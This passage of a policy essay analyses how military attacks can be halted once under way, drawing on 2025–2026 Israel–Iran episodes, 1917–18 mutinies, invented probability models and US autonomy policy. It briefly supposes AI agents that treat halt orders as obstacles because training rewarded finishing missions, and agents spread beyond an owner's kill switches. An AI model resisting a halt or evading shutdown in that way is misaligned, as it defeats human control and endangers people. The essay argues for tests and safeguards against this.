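In the Times's account, a halt order had to reach crews who were already flying, while in Trump's the forces were still waiting for a final approval that never came. The arrangement Trump described is safer, because an operation that needs final approval stops by default if nobody gives it or the link to the president fails. Trump told NBC that the planes would soon have taken off and that events would have reached a point where "you could not turn back," according to TWZ's *Here’s Everything We Know About The U.S. Strikes On Iran*.

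Six years later, most of the Israeli aircraft sent to strike Iran did turn back. On June 24, 2025, hours after a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had begun, Israel's government said that Iran had fired three more missiles, and it sent jets toward Tehran in reply. Axios' *Trump successfully pressures Israel to scale back retaliation strike in Iran* (2025) reports that Trump, who had no authority over Israeli pilots, publicly demanded that Israel bring them home and telephoned the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who did. An Israeli official said that Netanyahu refused to cancel the strike completely because Iran's violation needed some response. They agreed to cancel the strikes on a large number of targets and hit one radar outside Tehran.

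Trump told reporters that morning that the Israelis had called back the planes and "didn't do anything" (Trump, 2025, *Remarks on the Situation in Israel and Iran*), but Netanyahu's office said that the air force had struck a radar installation and then held off (Michigan Public, 2025). Despite this disagreement, Israel's commanders were able to cut a large raid down to a single target while the jets were on their way.

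The aircraft were easier to stop than Guderian because they were still in contact with headquarters, their crews expected new instructions, and no pilot could win a victory of his own by carrying on. Jets also take long enough to reach a distant target for two leaders to argue by telephone. The three Iranian missiles could not turn back after launch. The two recalls are therefore good evidence that central control can stop crewed aircraft when its links work, but weak evidence about missiles or jammed networks.

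Both recalls also depended on a leader who was willing to stop. Netanyahu wanted the raid and cut it back because Trump pressed him. Central control let him do this, but it would have let him send every aircraft on to Tehran just as efficiently.

### Iran's isolated units, 2026

When the war with Iran began in February 2026, many Iranian units were ready to fight without a headquarters. Iran had decentralized its command after the war of June 2025 so that its forces would survive strikes on their leaders, according to TWZ's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026). The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several of the senior commanders who could have told those units to stop.

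On March 1 Iranian drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman, a country that had been mediating between Tehran and Washington. One struck a residence for foreign workers and injured one of them, The Jerusalem Post reported. Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) quotes Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, telling Al Jazeera that the attack was "not our choice." He said Iranian units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on "general instructions" they had received in advance.

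Six days later President Masoud Pezeshkian apologized to Iran's neighbors. The three-member interim leadership council on which he served had instructed the armed forces not to attack neighboring countries unless those countries attacked first. He blamed the earlier launches on forces that were "leaderless and had to act independently," according to MIA's *Iranian president apologizes for strikes on neighbouring countries* (2026). Egyptian Streets (2026) reported that he said the forces had a kind of "fire at will" authority.

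Missiles and drones were flying toward Gulf states even as Iran's president apologized for strikes on neighboring countries, according to Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026). Part of the problem was that the order to stop came from the president. The Revolutionary Guard, which controls Iran's ballistic missiles, had answered only to Khamenei and appeared to be choosing its own targets, Fortune (2026) reported. Even units with working communications might therefore have doubted that the president had the authority to stop them.

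Iranian officials had a reason to blame isolated units for attacks on countries they hoped to keep as friends. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles*, an opinion article, argues that because Iran hit Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours, the strikes suggest a regional operation planned in advance, not confusion. Azmi (2026), in *Why did Iran's president apologise?*, sees the president's apology as a possible sign of political repositioning inside Iran.

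Both explanations could be true. If Iran's leaders chose targets in the Gulf before the war and then died, their units could have kept working through the list because nobody with the authority to change it could reach them. Araghchi's phrase "general instructions" could describe a broad purpose that units interpreted for themselves, which would be a form of mission command, or a set of targets for them to attack, which would be a preset offensive that continued after its planners had died.

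The ceasefire of April 7–8 was the clearest test of whether attacks under way could be stopped. TWZ reported Iran's warning that word would take time to reach its units. India TV's *Strikes continue between Israel, Iran despite ceasefire announcement* reported that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, ordered all units to stop firing but called this a pause, not the end of the war. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S., Israel and Iran agree to a two-week ceasefire but attacks resume* (2026) reported that Iranian fire stopped for a time and then seemed to start again. Kuwait said that Iran launched 28 drones at it that Wednesday and severely damaged three power and desalination plants.

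At a Pentagon briefing the same morning, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Iran's command was so damaged that its forces "can't really talk and coordinate" and might still shoot here and there (CNN, *Pentagon Gives Update on Iran War After Ceasefire Reached*, 2026). According to Fox News, he advised Iran to find a "carrier pigeon" for its troops in remote places. Hegseth was presenting the damage as a victory, so he too had a motive to describe Iran's forces as cut off. But if he was right, the American strikes on Iran's command posts had also made the ceasefire harder for Iran to carry out.

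An Iranian unit that fired on April 8 may not have received the order to stop, or may have refused it. The Soufan Center's *An Already Tenuous Ceasefire in Iran Hovers on the Verge of Collapse* (2026) leaves open whether the cause was decentralized command or opposition to the deal within the Guard. A unit may also have thought it was obeying orders, because Iran had accepted the ceasefire on condition that attacks on Iran ended, and someone attacked an Iranian oil refinery on Lavan Island before the later barrages. A crew on the coast could have taken that attack as the end of the ceasefire.

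Observers at a British air base photographed an American B-52 bomber that had taken off the day before and returned with its weapons still under its wings, apparently because commanders had cancelled its mission.

Iran's leaders could eventually restrain their forces. Israel and Iran exchanged strikes in June for the first time since the April ceasefire, and both seemed to back off within hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel and Iran appear to pause strikes after trading fire* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Iran says halts Middle East attacks as US holds fire* (2026) reported that in late July, after fighting with the United States had resumed, an Iranian army spokesman said Iran had halted its attacks because the Americans had held their fire for two nights. In April, that restraint came only after Kuwait had lost three plants, and the public evidence does not settle how much of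 the delay came from the instructions given in advance.

### Refusal from below

People who carry out an attack can end it. In the spring of 1917, after a French offensive on the Aisne had failed with heavy losses, soldiers in roughly half of France's infantry divisions took part in mutinies. Most were willing to hold their trenches but refused to attack again. The new commander, Philippe Pétain, suspended large offensives and gave the men more leave. Courts-martial condemned several hundred soldiers to death, though the army executed about fifty at most. The war went on, but for a time the mutinies kept French generals from ordering large offensives.

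The German fleet's planned last sortie, in October 1918, never took place. Germany's new chancellor, Prince Max of Baden, was seeking an armistice. Admiral Reinhard Scheer, the head of the naval command, approved a plan to send the High Seas Fleet out for a final battle with the British and did not tell the chancellor. The admirals thought the navy's honor required a battle, and hoped a good showing would help preserve a German fleet after the war.

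Rumors spread through the ships as they gathered off Wilhelmshaven on 29 October. Many sailors believed their officers meant to sacrifice them and wreck the peace talks. Crews on several battleships refused to raise anchor, and stokers on some put out the fires under the boilers. Some of the men said they would defend the coast against a British attack but would not sail out to attack the British. Admiral Franz von Hipper, who commanded the fleet, postponed the sortie and then cancelled it.

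Loyal torpedo boats aimed their weapons at two of the battleships, and officers arrested several hundred men. The navy then sent one squadron to Kiel, where sailors demanded the release of their comrades. Within days they controlled the city, and the revolt was spreading across Germany. The Kaiser lost his throne on 9 November, two days before the armistice.

In this case central control worked against the government's purpose. Admirals sent the order to attack down a working chain of command while concealing it from the chancellor. The sailors, who had no authority, did what the chancellor would probably have ordered if he had known. Saving their own lives must have mattered to them at least as much as peace did, but that also gave them a reason to oppose the attack.

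Governments cannot count on soldiers to refuse an order to attack. Most soldiers in most wars have carried out such orders, and those who refuse run great risks. In September 1917 the German navy shot two sailors for their part in protests. The men off Wilhelmshaven had a rare combination of advantages. They had heard about the plan in time, they lived close together, and each battleship needed more than a thousand of them to sail and fight. The B-52 that returned to England carries a crew of about five, and an attack drone has nobody on board who could refuse.

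## Which arrangement is hardest to stop

A halt can fail at many points before anyone has a chance to refuse it. Someone has to see that the attack should end, a person with enough authority has to decide to end it, and somebody has to send the order. Each unit has to receive the order, believe it is genuine, understand it and obey it. The units then have to disengage without leaving one another exposed. Guderian understood his first halt order in May 1940 and evaded it, whereas some of the Iranian units that fired after the ceasefire of April 2026 may never have heard about it.

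None of the four arrangements is the easiest to stop at every step. The table compares them for an attack that planners fixed in advance and that has already begun.

| Step | Easiest under | Hardest under |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sees that the attack should end | Central human for a political reason, delegated human for something visible at the front | Delegated AI |
| A person with authority decides | Delegated human, because a captain can also stop one company | Central AI, if the staff defer to the software |
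| Somebody sends the order | Central AI, with one cancellation | Delegated human, with a message to every leader |
| Units receive it | Either central arrangement, because headquarters needs working links anyway | Either delegated arrangement, because units can operate without links |
| Units believe it | Central human, because crews expect new instructions | Delegated AI, if an agent can check only a code |
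| Units understand it | Delegated human, because leaders know the purpose | Delegated AI, if every copy shares a misreading |
| Units obey it | Central AI | Delegated human |
| Units disengage safely | Either central arrangement | Either delegated arrangement, if units cannot talk to each other |

### Noticing that an attack should end

Who first learns of a reason to stop an attack depends on the reason. News of a ceasefire reaches the capital first, but a platoon will see enemy soldiers waving a white cloth long before anyone at headquarters hears of it. A captain can stop one company at once but has no authority over the others, while a general can stop them all but may learn about the white cloth too late.

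A planning system designed to compare an attack with its schedule will show good progress when every strike lands on time, even if the enemy has offered terms that morning. It may also give the commander five ranked ways to continue and no option to stop. Designers could easily fix this by including a halt among the choices in every update, with an estimate of which units it would expose.

Someone also has to monitor the software once it is in service. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and supporting tactical decisions. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten is a small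 sample from more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, but Pentagon guidelines had called for real-time monitoring since 2021. Richard and colleagues also point out that when AI agents hand work to other agents, everything speeds up and the operator has less time to intervene.

Software reduces the number of people who help prepare an attack and could object to it. Suppose each person working on a target list has a one-in-1,000 chance of noticing a serious mistake and speaking up. With 2,000 people, the chance that at least one does so is 86 percent. With 20 people, the number who did comparable work in the Army's exercises with Maven, it is 2 percent. In practice, staff officers influence each other and their superiors can ignore them, so the gap may be smaller. If drones carry out the attack, there are also no crews who could refuse orders, as the sailors at Wilhelmshaven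 did.

### Getting the order through

Under central AI, one cancellation can change the whole schedule but may not stop the units. If headquarters sends a unit its instructions one step at a time, it can stop the unit by sending nothing more, and a broken link will also stop it. If the unit received the whole script before the attack, headquarters has to reach it with a new order. Aircraft flying under an air tasking order, for example, already have their script when they take off. A preset offensive therefore gives up one of the advantages of central control.

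Jamming can block a halt order under any arrangement. A headquarters that directs its units constantly will notice within minutes when one stops answering. A unit that acts on intent may stay silent for hours to hide from the enemy, so headquarters cannot tell from its silence whether it received the order. Hepworth and colleagues note that a subordinate can become isolated from the team's purpose deliberately or by accident. Commanders therefore need an acknowledgment from each unit and another way to reach the ones that do not answer, such as a relay aircraft or a neighboring unit.

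The side under attack usually wants a halt order to get through, but its jamming disrupts halt orders along with other messages. Two governments that agree on a ceasefire could agree to stop jamming for the first hour. They could also let each other's relay aircraft fly near the front, although both would find that hard to accept during a war.

A halt must also reach every agent working on the mission, so an agent that has passed part of its task to others must pass on the halt too. Nichols writes in War on the Rocks that he places some of his hobby agents on rented computers so that their mission would survive the loss of his home equipment. He keeps kill switches, but unplugging the machines in his basement would no longer stop them all. A military force that spreads its agents out to survive missile strikes will have the same difficulty on a larger scale.

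### Forged orders

An enemy under attack would benefit greatly from sending the attackers a convincing fake order to stop. Units therefore have good reason to distrust halt orders, and they can end up disregarding a genuine one.

Suppose commanders order a halt in 1 percent of attacks and the enemy sends a forged halt order in 5 percent. A unit that cannot check the orders can expect only one in six to be genuine. If the unit has a code check that accepts 99 percent of genuine orders and 2 percent of forgeries, about 91 percent of the orders that pass are genuine, so the unit should normally obey them. A stricter check would catch more forgeries but also reject more genuine orders, perhaps because the unit's codes are out of date or the officer who held the current ones is dead.

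A captain who has worked with the colonel for a year can also verify an order by asking a question that only the colonel could answer. Recognizing the colonel's voice is much less useful now that software can imitate it. An AI agent could look for supporting evidence, such as whether neighboring units are pulling back. But an enemy could fake that evidence too, so engineers will probably prefer to rely on codes.

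Ignoring a genuine order to halt is usually worse than obeying a forged one, because the unit may attack a country that has just agreed to a ceasefire. A unit that obeys a forged halt usually loses an opportunity, although it may also leave a neighboring unit in danger. Armies could therefore require less proof for an order to stop than for an order to start, except when stopping would expose someone else to danger.

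Codes can verify that a message is authentic, but not that its sender has the right to send it. That right was in doubt in March 2026, when Iran's president told the armed forces not to attack neighboring countries. Units have to know before an attack who may stop it and who takes over if that person dies.

### What "stop" means

Suppose that the ceasefire takes hold at 0510 during the scripted attack on Hill 210. The 1st Platoon is firing from the stone wall, mortar shells are landing on the summit, and the 2nd Platoon is getting ready to assault at 0515. A radio message that says only "stop" leaves the soldiers to work out whether they may return fire and whether the 2nd Platoon should lie down where it is or go back. A fuller order might read:

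> Cease fire now. Mortars stop and stay ready. 2nd Platoon returns to the orchard. 1st Platoon stays behind the wall to cover it and fires only if the enemy fires at us. Nobody crosses the mill road. Tell me when 2nd Platoon is in the orchard.

A captain who knows why governments call ceasefires could work out most of this from one word. An agent might manage it too, but it could also obey the word in a way nobody wanted. It might stop moving but keep firing, or leave the machine guns alone but fire on a truck that has just appeared. Commanders can reduce the risk by writing the halt order at the same time as the attack order and rehearsing both. The advance instructions to machines that Devitt proposes could include a halt order for each stage of an attack, and planning software would make these orders quick to draft.

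An AI agent lacks the career motive that François and Guderian had for winning unauthorized battles, but it may treat a halt order as an obstacle if its training rewarded finishing missions. Testers can check for this by sending halt orders at unexpected moments, especially when the agent is close to success.

### Attacks that stop halfway

When only some of the units stop, the result can be worse than if none had. In the raid on the missile factory, the bombers need the jamming aircraft when they enter the gap in the enemy's defenses at 0205, and the tanker on the way home. If the government calls off the raid at 0203 but the message reaches only the jamming aircraft and the tanker, those aircraft turn for home and the bombers enter the gap without jamming. The bombers may still hit the factory, but they will have no tanker on the way back, and some of the crews will probably be lost.

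To avoid this, the supporting aircraft should leave last. The jamming aircraft should stay until the bombers report that they have turned back, or until fuel runs low, and the tanker should wait too. A headquarters that wrote the schedule can work out this order easily. Units with delegated authority can follow a simpler rule and keep protecting a neighbor until it confirms that it is safe, but this requires a link to the neighbor.

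Infantry have the same problem. If one company halts while the next keeps advancing, the enemy can enter the gap between them. A halt during a river crossing may leave half a battalion on the far bank with the water behind it. Stopping ten minutes later, when everybody is across, may save lives, although people on the enemy side may die in those ten minutes.

Planners can mark the points at which an attack could stop safely. In the raid, one such point comes before the bombers enter the gap. But the ships launch cruise missiles at the radars at about 0100, an hour before the missiles arrive. Unless the missiles can receive new instructions in flight, the last chance to stop the whole raid comes before that launch, and a minister who thought the raid began at 0200 would miss it.

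### Fifty units and one halt order

In an invented example of a large force, headquarters orders 50 units to stop. If the units are human and have delegated authority, each has a 98 percent chance of stopping, whatever the others do. If the force is centrally directed, one system has a 95 percent chance of stopping every unit and otherwise stops none. If the units are AI with delegated authority, all running copies of one model, each has the same individual chance of failing as a human unit, and there is also a 3 percent chance that every copy misreads the order.

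| Force | All 50 stop | Average number that continue | All 50 continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated human units | 36% | 1.0 | Practically never |
| One central system | 95% | 2.5 | 5% |
| Delegated AI copies | 35% | About 2.5 | 3% |

The chance that all 50 human units stop is 0.98^50, or 0.36. For the copies, it is 0.97 × 0.36, or 0.35. On average, 2.47 copies continue, 1.5 because of the shared misreading (0.03 × 50) and 0.97 because of ordinary failures (0.97 × 1).

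The central system stops the whole attack far more often than the human units do, but it leaves more units fighting on average because, in the rare cases when it fails, every unit continues. With human units, the chance that five or more continue is about one in 300.

A few units failing to stop is a different danger from the whole force failing to stop. If one unit out of 50 keeps attacking after a ceasefire, the government can tell the other side which unit it is and roughly where. The other side can see that the rest of the force has stopped, and nearby units can go and find the straggler. The straggler may still kill people, and its attack could give opponents of the ceasefire a pretext to end it. But if all 50 units continue, the other side sees a full attack after a promise to stop. It may reasonably conclude that the promise was a trick and retaliate with its full force. There would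 also be no units in the field that had stopped and could restrain the others.

Which danger is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of attacks. If a single shot would wreck the ceasefire, the central system is much safer, because the chance that at least one unit continues is only 5 percent, against about 64 percent for the human units. If ten attacks are ten times as bad as one, the human units are safer. If each attack also makes retaliation by the other side more likely, so that ten attacks are a hundred times as bad as one, the average harm is about 2 for the human units, 77 for the AI copies and 125 for the central system, counting the harm from one unit continuing as 1.

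The ranking of the averages depends on the invented probabilities. A central system that was 98 percent reliable would also leave an average of one unit attacking. In practice, human failures are also correlated, because one jammer may cut off ten companies in the same valley, and their leaders may all have heard the same rumor that the ceasefire is false.

### When a unit hears nothing

The 2 percent of units that fail to stop in this example could do so for several reasons. Losing contact differs from the others because commanders can decide beforehand what a unit will do when it happens.

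Command by negation lets a unit that hears nothing continue. Armies can reverse the default in several ways:

- With expiring authority, a unit may attack until a stated time, such as 0530. After that it may defend itself but may not start another attack without new permission.
- An area limit lets a unit attack only on one side of a line.
- A phase limit lets a unit finish one stage of the plan and then requires it to wait.
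- Fresh consent means that a person has to approve each new phase, and that without an approval the phase does not begin.

An expiry time is probably the most robust of these limits, because a machine needs only a clock to follow it. An area limit works only if the machine can determine its position, and an enemy can jam or falsify satellite navigation signals. A phase limit depends on the machine detecting that the phase is complete, which is easy for a missile strike and harder for an instruction such as "secure the village."

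Suppose that three quarters of the individual failures in the example come from lost contact, and that expiry, which needs no communications, stops all of those units. The chance that each unit continues falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance that all 50 human units stop rises from 36 percent to 78 percent, and the average number that continue is 0.25.

The AI copies gain less from expiry. In 75 percent of cases all of them now stop, but on average about 1.7 still continue, 1.5 of them because of the shared misreading. Expiry might also stop copies that misread the halt, because their authority would run out too. But a model that misreads a halt could also misread its expiry rule or mistake another message for a renewal. Engineers can guard against this by putting the clock in a simple separate device that the model cannot override.

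Authority that expires unless renewed can help a centrally directed force too. If three quarters of the central system's failures come from a destroyed headquarters or a dead link, expiry cuts the chance that all 50 units continue after a halt order from 5 percent to about 1.3 percent. But a person has to grant the renewals, because planning software that renews every unit's authority on schedule will keep doing so if it fails to register the halt.

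A unit out of contact continues until its authority expires. If that authority lasts an hour and the order to halt comes at a random moment in that hour, the unit will continue for 30 minutes on average.

### What the limits cost

All these limits make jamming more useful to the enemy, because an enemy who can keep a renewal from arriving can stop the attack without defeating it. In this respect, a force whose units stop when they lose contact is worse off than one whose units carry on.

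Nichols wants AI agents to carry on when cut off, too. He says commanders who trust their agents to follow their intent without contact can accept more risk and will have more ways to succeed. An agent that returns to base whenever someone jams its radio would not meet his standard, and he is right that it would be a poor weapon against an army with good jammers.

A rough comparison shows when the cost is worth paying. Let h be the chance that commanders will order a halt during a phase of the attack. A unit out of contact that continues after a halt does harm H. A unit out of contact that stops when the attack should have gone on costs the force L. If units lose contact equally often whether or not there is a halt, expiry is worthwhile when

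hH > (1 − h)L

If commanders halt one phase in 20, H has to be more than 19 times as large as L. A strike on the capital of a country that is negotiating a ceasefire probably passes that test easily. A platoon clearing a trench probably fails it, because a few more minutes of fighting by one platoon seldom changes the politics of a war, while stopping halfway along the trench could get soldiers killed.

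Expiry can itself produce a half-stopped attack, because units that miss their renewal stop while the others go on. Planners could prevent this by holding the next phase until every unit has consent, but they would do better to design each phase so that it can work with a unit or two missing. If each of 50 units has a 1.5 percent chance of missing the message, all 50 will receive it only 47 percent of the time, so waiting for every unit would hold up more than half the attacks that should have gone ahead.

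Shorter authorizations limit how long a unit that has missed a halt order can continue, but they cause more units to stop unnecessarily and require more radio messages, which can reveal positions. In a six-hour attack with hourly renewals, a unit needs five renewals after the initial order. If each has a 1.5 percent chance of failing, three or four of the 50 units will stop early unnecessarily. With renewals every ten minutes, about 20 will.

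Where a unit is when it has to stop also matters. Bombers that have not received consent to proceed can turn back before they enter enemy airspace, but a company in the middle of a minefield may be safer going forward. A sensible expiry rule therefore specifies what the unit should do next, which may vary by location.

Commanders could let a unit's permission to open new attacks expire quickly while leaving it free to defend itself, move and rescue the wounded for as long as necessary. The unit would keep much of the freedom that mission command intends, but it could no longer open new attacks, which are what a government is most likely to want stopped.

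### What U.S. policy requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which already contains something like an expiry rule and an area limit. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will finish each engagement within the time and area that commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement."

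The directive also requires that operators have clear procedures for switching off a weapon's functions and that engineers protect the weapon against tampering and outside interference, which should make forged orders harder to send. It lists jamming and false signals among the causes of failure that designers must consider. It defines "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons as ones an operator can stop before they do unacceptable damage.

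Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this for an urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they fire only at equipment. Command by negation is easiest to justify for these defensive weapons. A crew that waited for consent might lose the ship, and the defense largely ends by itself when there are no more missiles to shoot down, whereas an offensive has no such natural end.

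These rules apply to each engagement separately, so a thousand missiles could each strike the right place at the right time while the operation continued after the government wanted it to end. They also define success as doing what commanders and operators intended. A drone that has been out of contact since before a ceasefire and strikes its assigned target on schedule does what its commander intended at launch. The directive does not require the drone to have a link through which the commander could communicate a change of intention.

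The directive mostly does not cover planning software, because it excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon. A program that schedules hundreds of strikes is therefore exempt, even though halting them would depend heavily on it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* considers treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which it says would require a new definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

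The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year after that. According to CSIS, President Trump issued the memorandum on June 5, 2026, which put the deadline at September 3. The update is meant to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities."

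The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control to accomplish a lawful objective, so a planning program cannot be part of the chain. It seems to follow that a person's order to stop always outranks a program's schedule, although the memorandum never defines "respect." It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action, but does not specify how quickly that action must work or what should happen when the communications link is down.

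The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Commanders have reason to want this, since a vendor could otherwise shut down a system in the middle of a battle, but it also removes one outsider who might have refused to let an attack continue. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI. An attack that the chain of command wants to continue would therefore face few outside obstacles.

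No revised directive seems to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though one may exist. The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April without announcing it, and Bloomberg reported the revision only in June.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the April doctrine looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring," whereas humans initiate them in current practice. If software begins an action and a person only monitors it, the default changes, and the action goes ahead unless the person stops it. This would be command by negation with a machine as the subordinate. An operator who is distracted, overloaded or out of contact would in effect have consented. The doctrine describes a possible future, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not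 select or strike targets autonomously.

Another defense official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop," according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no operator after activation. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and a commander could exercise that judgment hours before the strike.

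Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for the previous update, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a new one because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would like Congress to pass a law setting out the human role in decisions about force. A Senate defense bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, and would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. But the bill does not define that judgment, so an officer's approval of a three-day plan on Monday might count for a strike on Wednesday, even if a ceasefire began on Tuesday.

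A revised directive could address these gaps without forbidding any weapon. It could require a person to set an expiry time for every attack by a machine that may lose contact, and forbid software from renewing it on its own. It could extend the rules on stopping to the programs that schedule strikes. It could also require planners to write and rehearse a halt order for each preset attack, including the sequence in which units leave.

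The Pentagon has little time to settle such rules before it expands its use of these machines. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems should be ready to begin operating by October 1, 2027. A November 30 memo asks for a nominee by January 7 to lead the command. The memo's mission statement is about building cheap uncrewed forces quickly and sustaining them in combat.
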